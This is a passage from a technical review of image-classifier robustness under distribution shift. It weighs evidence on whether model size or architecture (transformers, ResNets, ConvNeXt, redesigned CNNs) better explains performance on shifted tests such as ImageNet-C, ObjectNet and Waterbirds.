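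The group pretrained both networks on 1, 5 or 13 million images from ImageNet-21K, largely the same collection that the Swin group calls ImageNet-22K. For each network, they combined each of these dataset sizes with training runs of 112,000, 457,000 and 1.12 million steps, giving nine combinations. They then fine-tuned every network by continuing its training on the 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet. They used eight shifted tests: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and four tests made from video frames. Two of the video tests count a frame as correct only if the network also labels the neighbouring frames correctly.

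The paper gives the gain from size as a relative reduction in errors. If ResNet-50 gets 50% of the images wrong and ResNet-101x3 gets 40% wrong, the reduction is 20%. Averaging the published reductions over the eight tests gives these figures:

| Training steps | 1 million images | 5 million images | 13 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112,000 | 5.6% | 12.5% | 16.9% |
| 457,000 | 6.5% | 13.9% | 21.2% |
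| 1.12 million | 1.4% | 3.4% | 18.4% |

The larger network made fewer errors in 68 of the 72 comparisons. The four exceptions all come from the longest training on 1 or 5 million images. The group suspects that the network overfitted in these cases, learning its particular training images instead of patterns that carry over to new ones. This problem was much milder when they pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of labelled photographs.

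The same figures show how much each network gained from extra data. The next table gives errors at the middle training length, scaled so that those of the ResNet-50 pretrained on 1 million images equal 100.

| Network and pretraining images | Errors on ImageNet-C | Errors on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1 million | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-101x3, 1 million | 89 | 96 |
| ResNet-50, 13 million | 88 | 91 |
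| ResNet-101x3, 13 million | 61 | 73 |

On ImageNet-C, the larger network alone removes about 11% of the errors and the larger dataset alone about 12%. If the two effects were independent, together they would remove about 22%, but they remove 39%. On ObjectNet, they together remove 27%, compared with the 13% expected if they were independent. This is good evidence that larger networks make better use of large datasets. No single figure describes how much size helps, because the same enlargement removes anywhere from almost none to a fifth of all errors.

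Djolonga, Yung and colleagues write that "the effect of scale overshadows all other dimensions", where scale means both the amount of data and the size of the network. They say that increasing the two together improves performance under shift disproportionately but clean accuracy only marginally. However, their grid of experiments has only two network sizes, which differ in depth, width and compute as well as parameter count. In a separate analysis of 39 models, they found that most robustness tests did little to distinguish types of model once clean accuracy was known.

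### Object size, position and rotation

To find out what the larger network had learned, the same group built a synthetic test called SI-Score. They cut 614 objects from 62 classes out of photographs and pasted them onto 867 plain natural backgrounds, varying the object's size, position or angle to produce 611,608 images. A network that is robust to changes in position, for instance, should be equally accurate wherever the object appears.

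With little pretraining data, the larger network was less sensitive to object size but no less sensitive to rotation. After pretraining on 1.3 million images, ResNet-50 was 39.7% as accurate on objects covering a tenth of the picture as on objects filling it, compared with 47.3% for ResNet-101x3. On upside-down objects, ResNet-50 kept 64.7% of its upright accuracy and ResNet-101x3 kept 62.9%. The larger network kept a smaller share at six of the nine tilted angles for which the paper prints values. These percentages compare each network only with itself, so ResNet-101x3 could still be more accurate at every angle.

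As the pretraining set grew to 13 million images, both networks' accuracy varied less with object size, position and angle, especially the larger one's. Accuracy improved more on objects near the edge of the picture than on those near the centre. The larger network apparently needed examples before it could classify rotated objects accurately, which fits the interaction between size and data in the grid.

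### A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters

Google later trained a far larger classifier, ViT-22B, which Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*. It has 21.7 billion parameters, over 800 times as many as ResNet-50. It was trained on about 4 billion JFT images, labelled partly automatically from a hierarchy of 30,000 labels. Training took 177,000 steps of about 65,000 images each, or roughly three passes through the dataset.

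The network differs from earlier ViTs in design as well as size. At around 8 billion parameters, training had become unstable because some attention scores grew so large that a patch drew almost all its information from one other patch. The group added a normalisation step to limit these scores. They also ran two parts of each layer in parallel to save time and removed some additive constants.

The table shows accuracy in percent for models trained only on JFT. To test them, the group translated JFT's labels into ImageNet's classes.

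| Model | Parameters (M) | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 70.7 | 62.9 | 52.9 | 81.4 | 51.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 73.9 | 66.9 | 58.4 | 86.8 | 64.6 |
| ViT-G/14 | 1,843 | 76.6 | 70.9 | 63.3 | 90.2 | 75.1 |
| ViT-e/14 | 3,926 | 76.7 | 71.0 | 64.4 | 90.6 | 75.3 |
| ViT-22B | 21,743 | 78.5 | 72.5 | 66.9 | 91.6 | 79.9 |

Every score improves with each increase in model size. In the upper rows, however, the effects of size and data cannot be separated, because ViT-B and ViT-L were trained on JFT subsets of varying size and for varying numbers of steps. The best comparison is between ViT-e and ViT-22B, in the last two rows, which according to the paper had the same training data. ViT-22B has 5.5 times as many parameters as ViT-e and scores 1.8 points higher on ImageNet and 1.0 to 4.6 points higher on the shifted tests.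 The changes to the architecture may account for some of this gain.

Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues describe the improvement under shift as "in line with the improvements on ImageNet", which is a weaker claim than that size adds robustness beyond clean accuracy. But their results for two models fine-tuned on ImageNet support the stronger claim. At an input size of 560 pixels, ViT-e and ViT-22B have almost the same clean accuracy (90.70% and 90.62%), but on ObjectNet ViT-e scores 72.53% and ViT-22B 76.70%. At 384 pixels their clean accuracies are identical, and ViT-22B again leads by about four points on ObjectNet.

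The evidence for an extra benefit of size comes mostly from ObjectNet, since at 560 pixels ViT-22B leads by less than one point on each of the other three shifted tests. The two models may also not be truly equal on ordinary photographs. At around 90% accuracy, many of the remaining errors on ImageNet may come from ambiguous or wrong labels, so the validation set may no longer show differences between models this good. The group notes that ImageNet accuracy levels off while ObjectNet accuracy keeps rising.

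The group also tested whether larger networks learn richer features by freezing three networks and training a small linear decoder on each to estimate distances in driving scenes. The average relative error was 0.222 for ViT-L, 0.204 for ViT-e and 0.166 for ViT-22B. ViT-22B produces longer feature vectors than ViT-e, which might have given its decoder an advantage, but the error remained 0.165 when the group compressed the vectors to ViT-e's length. ViT-22B's features therefore contain more usable information about the geometry of a scene. This might help with ObjectNet's unusual viewpoints, but the experiment did not test that.

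Versions of ViT-22B fine-tuned at 224, 384 and 560 pixels also all had a higher shape bias than any earlier vision model. The 384-pixel version reached 87%, compared with about 96% for people and 20 to 30% for most models. But the earlier models were trained on other datasets, so ViT-22B's lead could come from its size, its 4 billion training images or both.

Resolution affected the results even though all three versions had the same pretraining and almost the same number of parameters. On 17 shifted datasets from earlier comparisons of models with people, the 224-pixel version was the most accurate of all the models tested. The 384-pixel version came closest to human accuracy, and the 560-pixel version made the most human-like errors. The most accurate version under shift did not have the highest shape bias.

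### Parameters, patches and compute

More recent results suggest that parameter count is not always the relevant kind of size. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists ImageNet-C results for several ViTs, all trained on ImageNet-21K and then ImageNet. The ImageNet-C score rises with the severity of the corruption, so lower is better. The model names include the patch size and input size in pixels.

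| Model | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 at 384 | 8.7 | 22.2 | 52.1 | 26.9 |
| ViT-L/32 at 384 | 7.7 | 19.5 | 46.1 | 23.5 |
| ViT-L/16 at 384 | 7.7 | 17.7 | 41.3 | 21.3 |

ViT-L/32 has about 3.5 times as many parameters as ViT-B/32, and its average score is 3.4 points lower. The larger model's advantage grows from 1 point at the mildest severity to 6 points at the strongest. Both models use the same dataset, patch size and input size, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that model size affects robustness.

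Moving from ViT-L/32 to ViT-L/16 lowers the average by another 2.2 points, an improvement that parameter counts alone would not predict. Halving the patch width turns 144 patches into 576, so the network does roughly four times as much arithmetic per image. Its parameter count falls slightly, because the layer that converts each patch into a list of numbers takes in fewer pixels at a time.

The results for ViT-22B's smaller relatives include a similar case. When Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of each frozen network, ViT-B/32 scored 46.0% on ObjectNet, ViT-B/16 scored 56.0% and ViT-L/16 scored 63.8%. Using smaller patches added 10 points, while moving from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-L added about 8. This is weaker evidence than the matched ImageNet-C results because the three models may have been pretrained differently.

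The gain from size also appears in CLIP models, which learn to match images with their captions. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 33.3 and the larger ViT-L/14 scores 22.0 (lower is better), both trained on the DFN-2B dataset. Their patch sizes differ slightly, but hardly enough to explain an improvement of a third. With other training data, the same ViT-L/14 design scores from 21.7 to 28.9.

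### When the background predicts the label

In some datasets, a single irrelevant feature predicts the label for most of the training images, whereas the shifted ImageNet tests do not share one misleading cue. Researchers call such a link between feature and label a spurious correlation. Waterbirds, a standard example, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear over water, so a network can do well in training by using only the background.

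Researchers usually score models on such datasets by worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group of test images that share a label and background. The rarest group in the Waterbirds training set is waterbirds on land, with 56 images out of 4,795, so a network that misclassifies all of them loses only 1.2 percentage points of training accuracy. A large network could avoid even this loss by memorising the 56 images, without learning what distinguishes a waterbird from a landbird. This is a reason to doubt that extra parameters would improve worst-group accuracy.

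In one set of experiments, larger models were more robust only after pretraining. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained ResNets with 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers by the standard method, which minimises average error and uses no information about the groups. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error of networks pretrained on ImageNet fell steadily with depth and was about 18% lower for ResNet-152 than for ResNet-18. When the networks started from random weights, depth made almost no difference.

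Pham and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which blond men are rare, so a network trained to recognise blond hair may partly learn to recognise women. Larger networks did no better or worse on the worst group, even after pretraining. A second CelebA task, involving lipstick and earrings, gave the same result. They conclude that larger networks sometimes help and generally do no harm, and they recommend large pretrained models when the groups are unlabelled.

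When group labels are available, training with them improves worst-group accuracy much more than adding layers does. Pham and colleagues compare their standard training with other researchers' results from a method designed to reduce the worst group's error. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 39.5% with standard training and 84.6% with the specialised method. For blond hair on CelebA, the figures were 58.4% and 88.3%.

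A more recent study found even less benefit from size. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 from scratch. They tried four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a poor choice of settings is an unlikely explanation for their results. They tested three image datasets:

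- On Waterbirds, increasing the size brought no improvement.
- On FMoW, a set of satellite images in which the test pictures come from a different period and the score is for the worst region, ResNet-101 did better than ResNet-50. ResNet-152 brought no further gain.
- On Camelyon17, which contains microscope images of tissue, the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth. Hospitals prepare their slides differently, and a network can learn to rely on these differences. Size had no effect.

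Li and colleagues attribute such failures to how classifiers learn. Once a network can confidently label most training images from the background, those images produce almost no error signal, so there is little to push the network to learn features of the bird. The same is true of a larger network trained in the same way.

They wanted to rule out size as the reason for the success of their own method, a generative classifier, which learns what images of each class look like and picks the class that best accounts for a new image. It reached 79.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 32.2% for the standard classifier. But the generative classifier had 395 million parameters, while the largest ResNet in the comparison has about 60 million, so the ResNet experiments don't show how a standard classifier of equal size would perform. They did match sizes exactly in a text experiment,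 where changing only the training objective raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 61.4%.

Size had mixed effects on the generative classifiers too. A larger version did significantly better on FMoW, but under shift on Camelyon17, a smaller version beat one 5.5 times its size. Li and colleagues attribute the Camelyon17 result to overfitting on limited data.

### How far the size view can answer

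Defenders of size can reply that they would expect little benefit from it when a network is trained from scratch on a small dataset. In the grid of Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, the larger network's advantage nearly disappeared after long training on 1 million images, and Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000. The improvement Pham and colleagues found with pretrained ResNets supports this reply. ImageNet training may teach a network to recognise birds against many backgrounds, and a larger network may retain more of that ability when it is then trained on Waterbirds.

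The CelebA result is harder to reconcile with the size view, because the blond-hair task has 162,770 training images and the networks were pretrained, yet size still made no difference. Pretraining on ImageNet may do little to help a network separate hair colour from gender. If so, the size view also requires the pretraining data to contain examples that break the misleading connection, which a buyer often cannot check.

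Another objection is that size helps only because larger networks have higher clean accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that applies shifts such as a cartoon or painting style at gradually increasing strength, reports that larger models tend to be more robust and attributes part of this to their higher accuracy. Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, tested the objection statistically on 20 pretrained classifiers with 3.5 to 88.6 million parameters. Kirupakaran shrank the ImageNet validation images in steps and recorded the smallest scale at which each model kept a set fraction of its accuracy on full-size images.

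The logarithm of parameter count explained 37.3% of the variation in this smallest usable scale. Clean accuracy explained 79.2%, and the two together explained 79.3%. According to the fitted equation, a model with ten times as many parameters but the same clean accuracy could tolerate images smaller by less than 2% of the original scale. The data were also compatible with no difference.

This result is evidence against the idea that size improves robustness other than by raising accuracy, at least for shrunken images and networks under 90 million parameters. Enlarging a network could still improve robustness. If extra layers raised clean accuracy, and the same improvement helped the network recognise small images, size would be a cause of robustness but would have no separate effect in an equation that included accuracy. Kirupakaran compared finished models, so we cannot tell from the study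 whether this happened or whether better training recipes produced both the accuracy and the robustness.

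## The view that architecture matters more than size

Kirupakaran found that parameter count adds almost nothing to clean accuracy as a predictor of how well a model tolerates small images. Architecture could still have an effect. To test this, a researcher can take two networks with different architectures but about the same number of parameters and the same clean accuracy, and compare them under distribution shift. If architecture matters more than size, one should do clearly better.

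Many researchers who expect architecture to matter more than size also attribute its effect to attention. This is a stronger claim, because transformers differ from CNNs in many other ways, any of which could be responsible.

### A transformer and a CNN of equal size and accuracy

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier studies had compared a ResNet-50 of about 25 million parameters with a ViT-Base of about 86 million. Those studies had also trained the two models on different data, for different lengths of time and with different augmentation. The group instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-Small, which has about 22 million parameters, and trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs.

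The group trained DeiT-Small for fewer than the usual 300 epochs and dropped three of DeiT's standard measures against overfitting. This brought its clean accuracy to 76.8%, close to ResNet-50's 76.9%. Morrison and colleagues' comparison of DeiT-Tiny with ResNet-50 was weaker in this respect, because the two models' clean accuracy differed by four points.

DeiT-Small was much more robust to distribution shift than ResNet-50. Its mean corruption error (mCE) was 48.0, compared with 57.9 for ResNet-50. These figures appear to be plain average error rates, since ResNet-50's AlexNet-normalised score is in the seventies. On ImageNet-A, DeiT-Small's accuracy was 12.2% and ResNet-50's was 3.2%, although that test contains only images that ResNet-50s misclassified. On Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the images' real textures with painted ones, the accuracies were 13.0% and 8.3%.

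The training recipes still differed. ResNet-50 used the traditional recipe, with the simple optimiser SGD, a learning rate cut tenfold at three points and no strong augmentation. DeiT-Small used the AdamW optimiser, a learning rate that fell smoothly on a cosine schedule and three kinds of augmentation: RandAugment, MixUp (which blends two pictures) and CutMix (which pastes part of one picture into another). Bai and colleagues therefore retrained ResNet-50 several times, changing parts of its recipe.

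| Network and recipe | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | mCE | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, traditional | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, cosine learning rate | 77.4 | 3.3 | 56.9 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50, cosine and AdamW | 76.4 | 3.1 | 59.3 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-50, full DeiT recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, cosine, SGD, RandAugment and MixUp | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
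| DeiT-Small | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

ResNet-50 did worse with the transformer's optimiser and better with augmentation. With the recipe that worked best under shift (fifth row), it was still 4.3 points behind DeiT-Small on mCE and 5.9 points behind on ImageNet-A. Bai and colleagues conclude that differences in training recipe are "not the key" to the gap.

Their figures support a weaker conclusion. The better recipe closed 5.6 points of the original 9.9-point gap in mCE and about half of the gap on Stylized-ImageNet, but only a third of the gap on ImageNet-A. The comparison also slightly favors ResNet-50, because the group picked its recipe by its scores on these same tests and did no such search for DeiT-Small. But the recipe also lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by about a point, which accounts for some of the remaining gap. A fair estimate is that this change of architecture contributed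 three or four points on corrupted images at 100 epochs.

The same procedure gave a different result for deliberate attacks. When an attacker pasted four textured patches onto each picture, DeiT-Small kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. After retraining with RandAugment and CutMix, ResNet-50 reached 52.4%, higher than DeiT-Small. Retraining can therefore close a gap completely when the training recipe is the cause, but it did not close the gap for corruptions.

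### Distillation and a hybrid network

Bai and colleagues tried to transfer DeiT-Small's robustness to ResNet-50 by distillation, with DeiT-Small as the teacher. The student's accuracy on clean images (76.7%) nearly matched its teacher's, but its mCE was 54.2, compared with the teacher's 48.0. When they reversed the roles, DeiT-Small reached an mCE of 49.3, much better than its ResNet-50 teacher's 55.6 and almost as good as when it trained without a teacher.

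Some researchers trained a ResNet-50 to match a transformer's answers, and it did not gain the transformer's robustness. They take this as evidence that the robustness comes from the transformer's design and that training cannot transfer it. But the transfer may have failed because the ResNet-50 received the transformer's answers only for the training images. Networks that agree on ordinary photographs can still disagree on corrupted ones, so it had little chance to learn how the transformer responds to snow or motion blur.

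The group also built a hybrid of about 21 million parameters by feeding the output of a small ResNet into a small DeiT. Trained with the DeiT recipe, it beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet, but did worse than DeiT-Small. This suggests that transformer layers help, but it does not show that attention is the reason, because those layers also use different activation functions, fewer normalisation steps and their own fully connected parts.

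### Smaller transformers against larger CNNs

If architecture matters more than size, a small network with a good design should outperform a larger one with a worse design. Bai and colleagues tested this by training both families with DeiT's usual 300-epoch recipe.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | ImageNet-A (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.1 | 50.3 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
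| ResNet-101 | 80.2 | 45.8 | 17.6 | 11.9 |
| DeiT-Small | 79.9 | 42.8 | 19.2 | 15.1 |
| ResNet-200 | 82.1 | 40.8 | 23.8 | 13.6 |
| DeiT-Base | 81.8 | 38.0 | 27.9 | 17.9 |

ResNet-101 has about 45 million parameters, twice as many as DeiT-Small, and is slightly more accurate on clean images, but DeiT-Small's mCE is three points lower. DeiT-Base also beats ResNet-200, by 2.8 points. Those two models match in clean accuracy, but DeiT-Base is the larger, with 86 million parameters to ResNet-200's roughly 65 million.

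Size also matters in these results. Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 lowers mCE by 4.5 points, and quadrupling DeiT's size lowers it by 4.8. Replacing ResNet-50 with DeiT-Small, which has nearly the same number of parameters, lowers it by 7.5, though clean accuracy also rises by 1.8 points. Changing the design therefore lowers mCE more than either increase in size, but ResNet-200 is large enough to beat DeiT-Small on both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C.

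The lead on ImageNet-A also shrank, from 9.0 points between the two networks matched at 77% clean accuracy to 1.6 points between those matched at 80%. ImageNet-A was built from a ResNet-50's mistakes, and it is apparently less informative about CNNs in general once a CNN performs well above ResNet-50.

### Design changes that make a CNN more robust

Two members of the same group soon argued against its conclusion. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, added individual features of transformers, other than attention, to CNNs. They trained every network of DeiT-Small's scale with the same 300-epoch DeiT recipe. They matched networks by compute instead of parameter count, at 4.1 to 4.8 billion operations per image.

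Their starting CNNs were ResNets with depthwise convolutions. In an ordinary convolutional layer, each output channel combines all the input channels. With 384 channels in and out and 3 by 3 filters, that takes 384 × 384 × 9 weights, or about 1.3 million. A depthwise layer applies a separate filter to each channel and does not mix channels, so it needs only 384 × 9 weights, or 3,456. Even with 11 by 11 filters it needs 46,464, so it can use wide filters and still have far fewer weights than the ordinary layer.

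Four variants of this network, which differ in where the depthwise layer is placed and how wide the layers are, matched DeiT-Small's accuracy on clean images but were still well behind it on corrupted and stylised ones. They were already about level with it on ImageNet-R and the sketches, so the "robustness gap" at this stage appeared only on some tests. Wang and colleagues then made three changes.

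- They replaced the first layers, which shrink the image gradually, with a single layer that cuts it into separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels, as a ViT does.
- They widened the depthwise filters from 3 by 3 to as much as 13 by 13, so that each layer could draw on a larger region. The benefit levelled off at the largest sizes.
- They kept only one activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) and one normalisation step (which rescales the values) in each block, where a ResNet has three of each.

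The table follows the variant that ended up most robust. The ImageNet-C column is an error score, so lower is better.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 9.9 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| DeiT-Small | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| Depthwise ResNet | 79.7 | 12.9 | 47.9 | 42.9 | 30.8 |
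| with 16 by 16 patches only | 77.9 | 17.0 | 43.9 | 44.6 | 32.0 |
| with fewer activation and normalisation steps only | 80.5 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 47.2 | 33.1 |
| with all three changes | 79.2 | 20.2 | 40.9 | 48.7 | 35.2 |

With all three changes, each of the four variants beat DeiT-Small on all four shifted tests. Their leads on ImageNet-C were small, from 0.5 to 1.9 points. At four times the compute, three of the four also beat DeiT-Base on ImageNet-C, though the CNNs in that comparison used a training recipe designed for another network.

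Patches lowered clean accuracy by one to two points in every variant but reduced errors on corrupted images by four to six points. Using a stack of small convolutions as the first stage instead had roughly the opposite effect. In one variant it gave 79.6% clean accuracy and an ImageNet-C error score of 48.4, compared with 78.5% and 44.3 for patches. Of two networks with the same training recipe and similar compute, the one with lower clean accuracy can therefore be more robust.

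Larger patches helped in Wang and colleagues' experiments, whereas the ViTs in the previous section did better with smaller ones. The results are compatible because smaller patches also increased the ViTs' compute, while Wang and colleagues added or removed layers to keep compute constant.

They also repeated the distillation experiment. CNNs without the changes learned little robustness from DeiT-Small. The redesigned CNNs did better than DeiT-Small, but they also did so without distillation, which changed their ImageNet-C scores by about a point at most. The experiment weakens the claim that only transformers can have this robustness, but it doesn't show that a CNN can learn it from a transformer.

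The group chose filter widths and the positions of the remaining steps by trying many combinations, partly on the same robustness tests, but DeiT-Small had no comparable search. The half-point lead over DeiT-Small on ImageNet-C is therefore less impressive than the improvement of five to eight points over the original CNNs.

### ConvNeXt and the role of attention

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a family of CNNs that use many of the transformer's components and its style of training, but no attention. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) compared ConvNeXt with ViT, Swin and BiT (a family of widened ResNets), using published models pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet.

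They kept each model's own training recipe because they think training two families with a common recipe handicaps at least one of them. They criticise Bai and colleagues for weakening DeiT in this way. Their comparison therefore shows how good the available models are, but gives less information about why.

| Network | Parameters (M) | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
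|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 85.5 | 75.4 | 62.5 | 52.6 | 48.6 |
| Swin-B | 87 | 84.7 | 74.7 | 59.6 | 49.7 | 45.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 78.0 | 66.3 | 43.2 | 24.2 | 18.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 | 86.3 | 76.8 | 64.6 | 58.2 | 50.1 |
| Swin-L | 195 | 85.8 | 76.7 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 48.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 84.4 | 74.3 | 61.5 | 47.1 | 46.0 |
| BiT-R152x4 | 936 | 78.2 | 67.1 | 47.6 | 30.8 | 35.1 |

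ConvNeXt-B beats Swin-B on every test, while the larger versions are nearly tied and Swin-L leads on ImageNet-A. Without the extra pretraining data, ConvNeXt-B leads Swin-B by 4.5 points on ImageNet-R and 5.7 on the sketches, but by only 0.7 on clean images. The very poor ViT-B/16 results should count for little because the weights tested were probably weak. Even at the larger 384-pixel input size, the model reached only 79.4% clean accuracy, whereas Liu and colleagues list 84.0% for a ViT-Base pretrained on the same kind of data.

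Other comparisons also show that CNNs can be as robust as transformers. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) pairs five ConvNeXts with five Swins of very similar parameter count and clean accuracy, and tests them on computer-generated scenes. All five ConvNeXts were more accurate on these scenes than their Swin counterparts, including one that was less accurate on ImageNet. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024), RepLKNet-31B, a CNN with filters up to 31 positions wide, matches or beats ViT-Large on ImageNet-A.

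Attention is therefore unnecessary for matching the robustness of these transformers, though it could still be one of several ways to do so. Attention and wide filters both let a network combine distant parts of an image in its early layers, which might help when local detail is corrupted. Pinto and colleagues call it speculation that the borrowed components explain ConvNeXt's success, because too many things changed at once.

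Size still matters within ConvNeXt. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* reports that, for models trained only on ImageNet, going from 29 to 89 million parameters raises ImageNet-A accuracy from 24.2% to 36.7% and ImageNet-R accuracy from 47.2% to 51.3%. Pretraining the 89-million-parameter model on ImageNet-22K and using larger images raises ImageNet-A accuracy to 62.3% without adding parameters.

### Parameter count as a measure of capacity

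Comparing models "at equal size" requires a way to measure size. Pinto and colleagues argue that parameter count is a poor measure of capacity, by which they mean roughly how good a function a network can learn in practice. ViT-L/32 has about 307 million parameters and ViT-L/16 about 305 million, but ViT-L/32 needs about 15 billion operations per image and ViT-L/16 about 61 billion. ViT-L/16 has the smaller patches and did better on ImageNet-C in the previous section.

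They also point out that all these networks have more parameters than there are training images, so all should be able to fit the training set. On this argument, the networks differ because they learn different functions that fit the training set, not because some have more spare capacity. Which function a network learns depends on how its layers are arranged and how it learns.

ConvNeXt-B and BiT-R152x4 are both CNNs, but ConvNeXt-B beats BiT-R152x4 on every test in the table with less than a tenth of the parameters. This result depends partly on how the images were prepared, which Pinto and colleagues kept the same for all models. With the preparation that the software library timm recommends for each model, BiT-R152x4's accuracy rises from 78.2% to 84.5% on clean images and from 30.8% to 58.5% on ImageNet-A, where it overtakes ConvNeXt-B. ConvNeXt-B keeps its lead on the other three shifted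 tests.

The choice of preparation also affects a second example. The group writes that quadrupling BiT's parameters, from 232 million to 936 million, often brings only marginal gains. With the standard preparation, the larger network is even slightly worse on ImageNet-R and the sketches. With the recommended preparation, it scores 3.0 points higher on ImageNet-R, 5.6 on ImageNet-A and 4.2 on the sketches, which are modest gains for four times the parameters.

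Pinto and colleagues also computed two scores from generalisation theory, which use the values of the trained weights as well as their number. These did no better than simpler measures, and neither ranked models from different families in an order that matched their accuracy. One of them, the path norm, was 0.04 for a Swin-B with extra pretraining and −315 for one without it, though the two have the same architecture.

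This objection only slightly weakens the comparison between DeiT-Small and ResNet-50, because the two are close in compute as well as parameters, needing 4.6 and 4.1 billion operations per image. It matters more for claims that compare networks of different shapes by parameter count alone.

### Misleading cues

A common argument for attention is that a network that can relate all parts of an image should depend less on any one misleading part. Pinto and colleagues tested this with a simple artificial task in which each input joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In training, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so a network could solve the task from either half. At test time, they randomised one half and left the other intact.

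Randomising the vehicle photographs left accuracy between 99.6% and 100% for every network except ViT-L/16, which fell to 95.7%. Randomising the digits reduced every network to about 50%, no better than guessing. CNNs and transformers had both learned the digits and largely ignored the vehicles. This tendency to use only the simpler cue is known as simplicity bias.

The task is extreme because the digit predicted the label perfectly throughout training, so nothing in training pushed the networks to use other features. Since all the models failed, the test cannot rank them. The failures do show that attention alone does not prevent a network from relying on a shortcut.

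ImageNet-9, a test with natural photographs, separated the models better. It contains pictures whose backgrounds were replaced with one from either the same class or a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first kind to the second measures how much a model depends on the background. It was 2.9 to 3.6 points for the ConvNeXts, 4.0 to 4.3 for the ViTs, about 4.5 for the Swins and 4.5 to 7.0 for the BiTs. The least and most dependent models were thus both CNNs. Parameter count did not reliably predict the drop either, which was 4.5 points for a BiT with 387 million parameters and 5.8 points for the one with 936 million.

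### Stronger and weaker inductive biases

These comparisons would be easier to interpret if networks with stronger built-in assumptions were always more robust, or always less. The redesigned CNNs of Wang and colleagues point towards weaker assumptions, since wider filters relax locality. But removing activation and normalisation steps helped about as much in some variants, and those steps have little to do with space. Among transformers, the matched pair from Morrison and colleagues also favoured DeiT over the more local Swin on corrupted images. ConvNeXt, which keeps both locality and weight sharing, does at least as well as Swin. (Networks with further symmetries built in, such as indifference to rotation, come up in a later section.)

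An architecture's built-in assumptions probably help most when training examples are scarce. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks from scratch on ImageNet and a similar dataset, using anything from one image per class to the full sets. They measured how well each network's internal values predicted recordings from four visual areas of primate brains, and how closely its pattern of confusions between objects resembled that of primates. Both measures are of similarity to primate vision, so they are not direct evidence about accuracy under distribution shift.

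ResNets and EfficientNets, another family of CNNs, resembled the brain recordings fairly well even before training. ViTs and ConvNeXts started lower and needed more data to improve. With enough data, the families converged. The fitted curves have the form

likeness = ceiling − A × compute^(−α)

For the brain recordings, the ceiling was 0.48 and α was 0.16, so ten times the training compute removes about 31% of the remaining distance to the ceiling. For behaviour, the ceiling was 1 and α was 0.06, so progress is slower but continues. The best use of ten times the compute was about five times the data and twice the parameters.

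The gap between architectures closed with more data in this study, but the cause is uncertain. Gokce and Schrimpf class ConvNeXt with ViT as a network with weak inductive bias, although it is convolutional. They also trained these two families with their designers' recipes and all the others with a simpler common one, so the slow start of ConvNeXt and ViT during training may be partly due to the recipe. Only the difference that existed before training can be attributed to architecture with certainty.

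Holzinger and Colletti (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Drift Happens*. They trained networks on data up to a given year and measured the networks' accuracy on data from later years. Only one of their three datasets, Yearbook, consists of images, while the other two contain product reviews and summaries of scientific papers. Yearbook has 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, and the task is to label each as male or female. Hairstyles, clothing and photographic quality change over the century.

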